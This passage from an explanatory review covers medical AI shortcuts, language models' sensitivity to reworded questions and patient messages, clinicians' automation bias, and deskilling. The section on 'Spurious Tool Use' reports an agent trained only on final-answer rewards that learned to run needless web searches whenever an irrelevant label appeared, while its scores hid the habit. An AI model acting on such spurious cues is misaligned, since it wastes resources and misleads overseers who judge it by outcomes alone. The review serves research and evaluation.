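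The team then searched the fifth collection for a large subset of images where the correlation was as negative as possible. They found 55,000 images, 77 percent of the total, where it was −0.60, so networks that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on these images. Both correlations can hold because the better networks gained more on the remaining images than they lost on these. The patients for whom the generally better networks did worse included those with conditions of the lining around the lungs or an enlarged central chest.

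A search like this could find a bad subset by chance, so the team selected the images using some of the networks and measured the correlation on others. The reversal was weaker when the two sets of networks had different designs, but it did not disappear. The subset was not simply a set of hard cases, since the correlation was close to zero on the images that networks most often got wrong. General vision-language models showed no reversal, but Salaudeen and colleagues do not count this as evidence of robustness because those models may have seen the test images in training.

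In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Ghassemi says that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The 75 percent is for chest X-rays, but the 6 percent is for recognising objects in sketches. For detecting tumours in tissue slides from two hospitals, the figures were about 25 and 40 percent. Ghassemi's wording overstates the result, which was a negative correlation. Models that did better on average tended to do worse on those images, but the best one didn't necessarily come last. The correlation also doesn't measure how many diagnoses were wrong.

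### Research models and products on sale

These experiments tested research models, so they cannot show what share of marketed products rely on a shortcut. Trafton reports that by May 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology. Most published studies of medical image models don't test for shortcuts.

Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts* cites evidence that several hospitals deployed COVID-Net, one of the COVID-19 models with shortcuts, but it is unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

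The commercial mammography reader that de Vries and colleagues studied is the clearest example of a product whose output depended on something other than disease. A software upgrade raised the reader's recall rate by changing how the images looked, though it presumably did not change how many women had cancer. The test used past mammograms, so the reader's errors did not send any of the women for extra tests.

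A shortcut harms a patient when a hospital uses the model, the shortcut makes the model wrong about that patient, and nobody corrects the error. The experiments measured only how models performed on stored images, so they don't show whether anyone was harmed. More people may be exposed to shortcuts as developers build more products on shared pretrained models, because a shortcut in such a model can spread to many uses, as *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) points out.

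### Correcting a shortcut

Ghassemi's group also tried to close the fairness gaps. One method rewarded models for improving in the group where they did worst, and another forced them to discard demographic information. Both worked fairly well on new patients from the Boston hospital, with no significant loss of overall accuracy. On images from five other hospital datasets, overall accuracy stayed high, but some of the corrected models again had large gaps. The models that discarded demographic information were slightly fairer on those images. A hospital that buys a corrected model still has to test it on its own patients.

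Delzer and Bender compared five corrections, three of which use techniques for explaining a model's decisions. The table gives average accuracy in percent across the four combinations of diagnosis and cue. In the tissue images with strong bias, each hospital supplied 98 percent of one diagnosis. In those with milder bias, healthy tissue came equally from both hospitals, but 98 percent of cancerous tissue came from one. The last column covers a task where the shortcut occurs naturally. A network must classify the maturity of ovarian follicles by their cell layers but can use their size instead. A cue label records which version of the cue an image has, such as which hospital it came from.

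| Correction | Human input needed | Tissue, strong bias | Tissue, milder bias | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55.3 | 75.4 | 72.5 |
| Retrain the last layer on a balanced set (DFR) | Cue labels for a balanced set | 63.2 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| Retrain the network with more weight on groups where it does badly (Group DRO) | Cue labels for every image | 72.6 | 81.0 | 79.2 |
| Remove the internal signal linked to the cue (P-ClArC) | Cue labels for a representative sample | 72.1 | 81.5 | 76.6 |
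| Penalise sensitivity to that signal (RR-ClArC) | Cue labels for a representative sample | 81.3 | 75.1 | 79.8 |
| Add edited images as counterexamples (CFKD) | Expert judgements of edited images | 78.7 | 75.4 | 83.9 |

CFKD edits an image slightly until the network's answer changes. An expert then judges whether the correct diagnosis has changed too. For example, if only the colour has changed, the edited image goes into the training set with its original diagnosis. CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine tests, which also included photographs of faces and simple artificial images.

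The method did not help with the tissue images with milder bias, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because judging the edited slides requires specialist knowledge. The comparison also somewhat favors CFKD, because they used a second network trained on unbiased data in place of a human expert. That network judged four edited versions of every image, or 4,000 for each set of tissue images, work that a hospital would need a pathologist to do.

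The simplest correction, retraining the last layer, seems to work better with more labelled data. In the tissue tests, Delzer and Bender retrained it with only 8 images for each combination of diagnosis and cue, and accuracy rose by 6 to 8 points. In the follicle test, with 93 images per combination, it rose by 10 points. On four sets of face photographs, again with 8 images per combination, accuracy rose by 6 points on one set and by less than a point on two, and fell by about a point on the other. The method's inventors had used a balanced set a quarter of the size of the original training data, and they recommend using images that the network has not already seen. Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data, which probably put this method at a disadvantage.

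Scarce data also make it hard to choose a correction's settings. Except in the follicle test, the data for comparing settings contained only two images of each rare combination, so a poor setting could look good by luck. Even in the follicle test, which had more images, Delzer and Bender chose a version of P-ClArC that reached 76.6 percent on the final test, while one they rejected would have reached 81.1 percent.

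## Experiments on language models given medical tasks

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and produce text. Researchers can therefore separate cue from goal by rewriting a question, much as others edited X-rays. They keep the medical facts, change something that should not affect the answer (a *perturbation*), and compare the answers before and after.

Accuracy alone can miss the effect of typing errors. Suppose a chatbot advises 100 patients, 90 of them correctly. After someone adds typing errors to the patients' messages, five right answers become wrong and five wrong ones become right. Accuracy is still 90 percent, but ten patients received different advice because of their spelling. Researchers therefore also count changed answers. Since language models choose their words partly at random, careful researchers also repeat the original messages to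 see how often the answers change without added errors.

A drop in accuracy on new questions does not prove that a model was matching patterns, because the new questions may be harder, in which case doctors would do worse on them too. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the next model may not have the same weakness.

### A question with its answer removed

*Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes an altered exam question about a newborn whose foot turns inward. The condition usually resolves on its own, so the correct answer to the original question is "Reassurance". The altered version replaces that option with "None of the other answers", which is now correct because every other option is still wrong. A model that has worked out that the foot needs no treatment can reject the other options, but one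 that has only learned to link this description with the word "reassurance" may pick a treatment when that word is missing.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed an answer option in 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical questions. They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. They then gave six models both versions and asked them to reason step by step.

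| Model | Correct, original (of 68) | Correct, altered (of 68) | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 58 to 63 | 33 to 42 | 26 to 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38 |

The table gives a range for three of the models because the article's text and its own table differ on which of them had which drop.

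Bedi and colleagues attribute the drops to pattern matching because the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions. But the altered question also requires more certainty. Someone with a rough knowledge of newborns' feet could choose "Reassurance" as the most plausible option, but would have to be sure that every listed treatment was wrong before choosing "None of the other answers". No doctors or students answered both versions, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from this extra difficulty. The models may also have learned that "none of the above" is rarely correct in exams, a shortcut that would matter in exams but not in patient care.

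*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* compares models with physicians on questions that exploit the *Einstellung* effect, the tendency to stick with a familiar solution when the situation calls for another. Models including OpenAI's o1 did poorly compared with physicians and were overconfident in their answers. That gap cannot be due to the questions being hard for people. But the questions were designed to trap language models, so the gap does not show how often an ordinary case would mislead a model.

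The six models that Bedi and colleagues tested all came out in 2024 or early 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had the smallest drops and were the only two trained to reason at length before answering. This suggests such training reduces the weakness, though two models and 68 questions are thin evidence.

### Typing errors and tone

Patients' messages are written differently from exam questions. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered 61 messages attached to GPT-4-written summaries of cancer patients' records, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions. They made nine changes, including adding typing errors, extra spaces or capital letters, and making the tone more hesitant or more dramatic. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a smaller model specialised in medicine.

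For each reply, the team recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or receive a further clinical resource. The table shows results for the advice to manage at home, averaged over the four models. Each figure is the increase, in percentage points, over the rate when the team repeated the original message unchanged. The last column covers only messages for which the team had doctors' answers for comparison.

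| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Changed wrongly to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Hesitant tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

Typing errors changed the advice, but not clearly in one direction. This looks more like instability than a shortcut, because a shortcut would have favoured particular advice. Dramatic language moved the advice towards staying at home about twice as often as hesitant language did. The models may have learned to associate a dramatic style with less serious illness, but the experiment can't show what caused the effect.

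The results for tone are also harder to interpret. The smaller Llama model rewrote the messages and may have altered a symptom, although the researchers checked samples of its work. The same model classified the replies. The results for capital letters are clearer evidence, because a simple program made that change and could not have added or removed medical facts.

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, as in the example of the 100 patients. But accuracy fell on a separate set of 1,333 exam-style cases, which the models diagnosed both from written descriptions and in conversation with a simulated patient. All seven changes the team tried there reduced accuracy, by about 7 percent on average. One change was to swap the patient's gender. The team had excluded conditions that affect only one sex, but many other diseases are more common in men or in women, so a different diagnosis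 after a swap is not necessarily a mistake.

It is also unclear how consistent doctors' decisions would be when a case is altered. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares clinicians' treatment decisions with those of language models on such cases, and warns that some ways of presenting a case may hide or play down clinical information. A doctor who changed a decision for that reason would be reacting to a real loss of information.

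*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o became less accurate when a prompt firmly asserted an outside opinion, and it recommends hedged wording. Another person's diagnosis is normally evidence, so it is reasonable for it to have some influence on the model's answer, but a confident tone does not make a wrong diagnosis more likely to be right.

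GPT-4 and Llama 3 date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages describe models that developers have since replaced several times.

### Image questions without the image

Researchers can test models that accept both images and text by withholding the image. Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), which covers six leading models, including GPT-5, and six medical benchmarks. The models often chose the right answer even without the image.

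A correct answer without the image may come from the patient's history in the text, memorization of the published question, or a lucky guess. Using the history is sound medical reasoning. Correct answers without the image therefore mainly show a weakness in the benchmarks, because a high score does not prove that a model can read a scan. They do not prove that the model ignores a scan when it has one. Researchers can test that by swapping in an image that makes a different option correct and checking whether the model's answer changes to match. In a clinic, the best response to a missing scan would be to point out that it is missing, but a multiple-choice test gives no credit for that.

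### Chatbots advising the public

In the experiments described so far, the models received all the relevant facts in writing or from a simulated patient. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested what happens when ordinary people supply the facts. In their randomised trial, 1,298 participants received written scenarios about a person who falls ill, and had to identify what might be wrong and decide how urgently the person needed care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

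| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The participants with chatbots did no better than the control group. The same models correctly named a condition almost every time they had the full scenario, so the failures to identify conditions came mainly from the conversation rather than from gaps in the models' medical knowledge. Participants left out important symptoms, and they did not always pick the right condition from the several that a chatbot suggested.

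Even when given every fact, the models chose the wrong level of care in nearly 44 percent of cases, so a perfect conversation would still have left many people with bad advice.

The trial shows that a model can do well on a proxy and still fall short of the goal, though it doesn't test for pattern matching. The goal is for a sick person to get the right care, and the usual proxy is a correct answer to a complete written case. A doctor closes much of that gap by asking about what the patient has not mentioned. Bean and colleagues also found that conversations with simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with real people, so the losses that Gourabathina and colleagues measured in simulated conversations may be larger or smaller in real ones.

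### Microsoft's simulated diagnoses

Newer systems can do well at asking for missing facts. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests while a panel of AI agents debates the possible diagnoses. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the right diagnosis 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

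These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models only recognise exam phrases, because the system had to choose which facts to collect. They also suggest rapid progress. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, attributes much of the improvement to better underlying models, with the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The comparison with physicians is narrow because the study included no specialists, although hospitals usually send such hard cases to specialists or multidisciplinary teams. The study used 304 hard cases, and physicians without reference materials solved 22 percent of them, according to 박 (2026) in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean report. All the cases were simulations, and according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), they did not establish what would happen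 to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

*LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks* describes a study that took 21 general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, through 29 standard cases in stages. Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* reports that all of them named the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time when they had all the information. But they did consistently badly at the earlier step of listing the diagnoses worth testing for.

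Both studies tested GPT-5, so the age of the models can't fully explain the difference in results. Microsoft built a system around its models to organise the search for a diagnosis, and scored the final diagnosis. The other study used models as sold and also scored the intermediate steps. An error at one of those steps could harm a patient, for instance if a doctor used a model's list of diagnoses that left out a dangerous possibility.

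### High scores and consistent answers

An average score does not show whether a model would give the same patient the same answer twice, or answer a slightly different question correctly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this for 18 recent models in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their 544 questions involve non-medical tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, in which details change but the logic stays the same.

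The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. The average for those five models was 85.8 percent.

Some of this drop is expected, because the chance of at least one error grows with repeated tries. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try. If its errors had been random, it would have been right 16 times in a row about 70 percent of the time. The actual figure was 92.4 percent, because its errors were concentrated in about 2 percent of the questions, which it got wrong nearly every time. Repeating a question would rarely reveal such an error. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong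 and half from answers that varied between tries.

Rewording a question could expose an error that repeating it would not. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four versions of a question, it usually failed on just one version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions together produced 11 wrong answers. The models evidently had the skill that the family tests, but some detail of that one version caused them to fail.

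These results come closest to retesting the altered exam questions on late-2026 models. In 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. That is less than 1 percent of all answers, so newer models still make this kind of pattern-matching error, but it is uncommon on these tasks. The 8 percent is approximate because another language model sorted the errors by cause. About 73 percent of wrong answers came from misreading an image, which is a lack of ability rather than a wrong rule.

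Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and at least three of four people had got right, so the questions are not a fair sample of easy tasks. Even with this selection, the people were right only 90.8 percent of the time on the original question of each family, so the best models' average was higher than a typical person's.

How a hospital configures a model may matter as much as which one it buys. Most of these models can be set to use more or less computation for reasoning before they answer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 97.5 percent of the mathematical and rule-following families entirely right at its high setting, but only 55.1 percent at its low setting, which is cheaper to run.

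### A cue for choosing a tool

Language models increasingly act as agents that use tools, such as a web search or a program for calculations. Developers often train them by rewarding correct final answers, which leaves the choice of tool unsupervised. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a shortcut to this kind of training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 factual questions requiring a web search and 500 mathematics problems requiring calculation. In one run, every factual question began with a label resembling an entry in a web index. The label did not affect whether a search was needed.

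After training the agent, the researchers put the label on school mathematics problems, where a search is useless. The agent searched the web on 40.1 percent of them, compared with 0.9 percent of the same problems without the label. Its accuracy was 83.0 percent with the label and 84.4 percent without it, so a test of final answers would have missed the needless searches. A different cue, an instruction to put the final answer between tags, prompted fewer needless searches on these problems but lowered accuracy more, from 93.4 percent to 81.6 percent. Before training, the instruction had made almost no difference.

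The shortcut formed only under certain conditions. In other runs, the team attached labels suggesting computer code to the mathematics problems, but the agent did not develop a comparable habit of needless calculation. The agent had improved greatly at factual questions during training but hardly at all at mathematics, and Yang and colleagues infer that an agent links a cue only to a skill it is learning successfully. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code labels on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. The shortcut largely disappeared when the cue matched the tool in 70 percent of the training examples or fewer. The exact threshold is uncertain because the team ran each condition only once.

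This experiment leaves little doubt about the cause, unlike the altered exam questions. The researchers controlled the training data and tested the same problems with and without the cue, and agents trained without the cue showed almost no effect. The experiment does not show how often such cues arise by accident or whether much larger models pick them up as easily.

To reduce unnecessary tool use, the team had a second language model judge whether each use was necessary, and deducted half the value of a correct answer for each one that was not. Needless searches on the labelled problems fell to 0.2 percent, with no loss of accuracy. A system that orders medical tests could have the same fault, ordering an unnecessary scan and still reaching the correct diagnosis. Scoring only the diagnosis would miss this, but Microsoft's simulation also tracked the evidence its system requested and the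 estimated cost of the tests.

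## Experiments on whether people catch the errors

An AI system's error may do no harm if the doctor using the system notices it. Hospitals often rely on this check, but AHRQ, a US government healthcare research agency, warns that people do not always review AI output well.

To test whether people catch an AI's errors, researchers give professionals cases with known answers and make the AI's advice wrong on some of them. In the fullest version, participants judge some cases alone, some with correct advice and some with wrong advice. Suppose doctors get 75 of 100 cases right alone but only 60 with wrong advice. The *change in accuracy* is a loss of 15 percentage points. If 30 of the 100 answers they give after seeing wrong advice match it, the *rate of following wrong advice* is 30 percent. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation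 with trainee doctors, counts every such match as automation bias. This rate can overstate the influence of the advice, because some doctors would have made the same mistake alone.

### Wrong and missing marks on scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

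| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions often misled even the very experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to accept a category that was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for more tests. The experiment compares wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with unaided reading, so part of each gap may exist because the correct suggestions helped readers.

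*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. The AI had left these cancers unmarked, so the readers had no prompt to check. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

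*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that the AI's false alarms misled inexperienced readers more than very experienced ones. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the false alarms marked harmless variations that resemble an aneurysm, such as an artery that divides and rejoins. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false alarms as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. With only 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that experts are immune to the AI's false alarms.

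### A model with a deliberate shortcut

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians notice when a model uses a shortcut. They trained models to be biased. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

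The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three causes was. The study assigned each participant two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a biased model's predictions. About half the participants also saw saliency heat maps of the X-rays. Accuracy without AI was 73.0 percent.

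| Model | Change in accuracy, no heat map | Change in accuracy, with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps pointed to the fault, for example by highlighting low bone density in patients over 80, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. They reduced the harm by only 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which could be chance, though the trial doesn't rule out a useful effect. A clinician still has to recognise what is highlighted and realise that it is irrelevant. Someone who sees only three biased predictions also has little chance to spot a pattern across patients.

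Without heat maps, the standard model added 2.9 points and the biased one subtracted 11.3. By a rough estimate from these figures, such a tool would stop helping on average once about 20 percent of cases received biased predictions.

### Flawed advice from language models

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and critically evaluating its output. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which were unaltered for one group and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other.

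The group with flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases with flawed recommendations and 90.5 percent without. These averages appear to include the three cases with unaltered advice, and according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT. Flawed recommendations therefore probably lowered the scores of physicians who read them by more than 14 points. The course did not prevent this effect, and as Sánchez points out, the trial could not show whether the course reduced it because there was no untrained group.

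*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar result for blood disorders. When a model gave a biased response, physicians' second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The size of this effect is very uncertain because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to nearly 5,900.

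The age of the models matters less here than in tests of the models themselves. The Pakistani trial used planted errors, so it measured how physicians respond to a wrong answer. A better model changes how often they encounter one. Physicians may respond similarly to wrong advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

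### Why a plausible error is hard to notice

A user can notice a crash or an absurd output, such as a diagnosis of pneumonia from a picture of a foot, without knowing much about the case. But to reject a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia in an 84-year-old with breathing trouble, a doctor has to work out the real cause, which is the work the AI was supposed to help with. The error also looks reasonable because pneumonia is common at that age. The doctor may be relying on the same association as the model and take their agreement as confirmation.

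AI has helped more with scans than with open-ended diagnosis, and Sánchez hypothesizes that this is because its output on scans is easier to check. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The aneurysm study fits this hypothesis, since the readers who presumably knew aneurysm lookalikes best were not misled when the AI marked them.

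A direct test would show people plausible and absurd errors on the same cases and compare how many of each they caught. The experiments with mammograms, biased models and language models instead compared wrong advice with correct advice or no advice. Sánchez also found no direct test of whether fluent language makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

None of the nine main studies that Sánchez appraised gradually raised an AI's error rate during use. The mammogram experiment raised it abruptly, from no wrong suggestions among the first ten to 30 percent among the next 40. Sánchez was the only person selecting studies and did not aim to be exhaustive, so an experiment with a gradual increase may exist.

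A slow rise in an AI's error rate would probably be hard to notice. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans a week with an AI whose error rate rises steadily from 5 to 10 percent over a year. The weekly number of errors would grow from five to ten, increasing by one about every ten weeks. The radiologist would recognise only the errors that conflicted with their own reading or that a later test exposed, and it may take months or years to discover a missed cancer.

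### Helping reviewers to disagree

The most promising evidence of a remedy comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

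The gain may not mean that these physicians reasoned more independently, because the traffic light was itself advice from machines. The errors may also have been easier to detect than those in a hospital. Other models can often spot an error that a researcher has planted in one model's answer, but models trained on similar data may make the same errors on their own. If they all relied on the same misleading cue, the light could be green for a wrong answer.

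Asking clinicians to form an opinion before they see the AI's answer may also help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Explanations from language models had a particularly strong effect on physicians when shown first.

Explanations have a mixed record even when the AI is useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* cites a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5 percent, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

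In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch suggests showing users the probability behind each output and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammogram experiment tested neither idea. Displaying a probability is useful only while the model stays well calibrated, and Kopanitsa's intensive-care system did not stay well calibrated.

### When people and AI work together

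People can rely too much on AI in some cases and still do better with it overall. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme that randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). So if the AI caused radiologists to miss some cancers, it helped them find a larger number of others.

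Results for colonoscopy vary more. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without. But a trial at Zhou's hospital found no significant difference.

These trials show that people with AI can do better than people alone, but they had no AI-only group, so they don't show whether the combination beats AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with 50 physicians. According to Sánchez, the physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. A later trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, randomised 92 physicians,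 and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes the improvement with GPT-4 as modest.

According to an essay in *JAMA*, reported by Medical Economics, where AI alone is consistently better than people, it also does better than a person and AI together. The two can do better together than either does alone only if they make different mistakes and the person can recognise which of them is right. If a doctor and a model are each wrong in 10 percent of cases, but never in the same ones, a perfect judge could choose a correct answer every time. If they are wrong in the same cases because they rely on the same cue, choosing between their answers won't help.

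### Detection skills after using AI

A doctor who works with AI for long enough may also become worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues reported possible evidence of this in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy but still performed some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. These doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 unaided examinations from the three months after.

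The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed in those months could have caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors tired or short of time. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

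The share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent between the two groups, but this cannot explain the fall in the detection rate, because men had more adenomas and the change should have raised it. The detection rate for advanced adenomas barely changed, which suggests that the doctors were mainly missing less serious growths.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors may practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and pay more attention to other tasks. This becomes dangerous if nobody maintains the skills needed when the tool fails, so they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous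 trials.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent after its removal. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

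Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Their result doesn't rule out a lasting loss, though, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, close to the fall in the Polish study.

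### From test sessions to daily work

Short experiments show that wrong advice can mislead professionals, including experts, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in practice. Errors affected 30 percent of the main set of mammograms and half of the cases in the test of flawed ChatGPT advice, far more than a hospital would knowingly tolerate. If errors are rarer, fewer patients encounter one, but doctors may trust the tool more and miss a larger share of its errors. The total harm in practice is therefore probably lower than the experiments suggest, though the risk from a single error could be higher.

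Participants also knew that no patient would suffer from their answers. In a hospital they might take more care, order another test or ask a colleague, but they might also be tired or hurried. Over months of use, some would learn where a tool tends to fail. Others might learn to ignore it, a risk in sepsis care when most alerts are false. Human checks have also failed outside medicine, as when a remote assistant wrongly cleared an automated car to pass a school bus.

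MASAI and the colonoscopy studies took place during real care, so they are better evidence about results in daily practice. But they report averages over all patients and do not isolate the cases in which the AI was wrong. To identify those cases, a hospital could record each doctor's judgement before revealing the AI's, then compare both with the correct diagnosis once it was known. Sánchez proposes two related measures, how often clinicians override the AI and how well they perform without it, but notes that both still need to be tested as safety indicators.

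## Audits of a sepsis alert used in hundreds of hospitals

Hospital records show when a doctor ordered each test and drug, so they already allow a rough comparison between what doctors suspected and what an AI predicted. Researchers have made this comparison for the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert used in hundreds of US hospitals. The first version did no better than chance when researchers excluded the scores it gave after doctors had begun to act. The second version does much better, although most of its alerts are still wrong.

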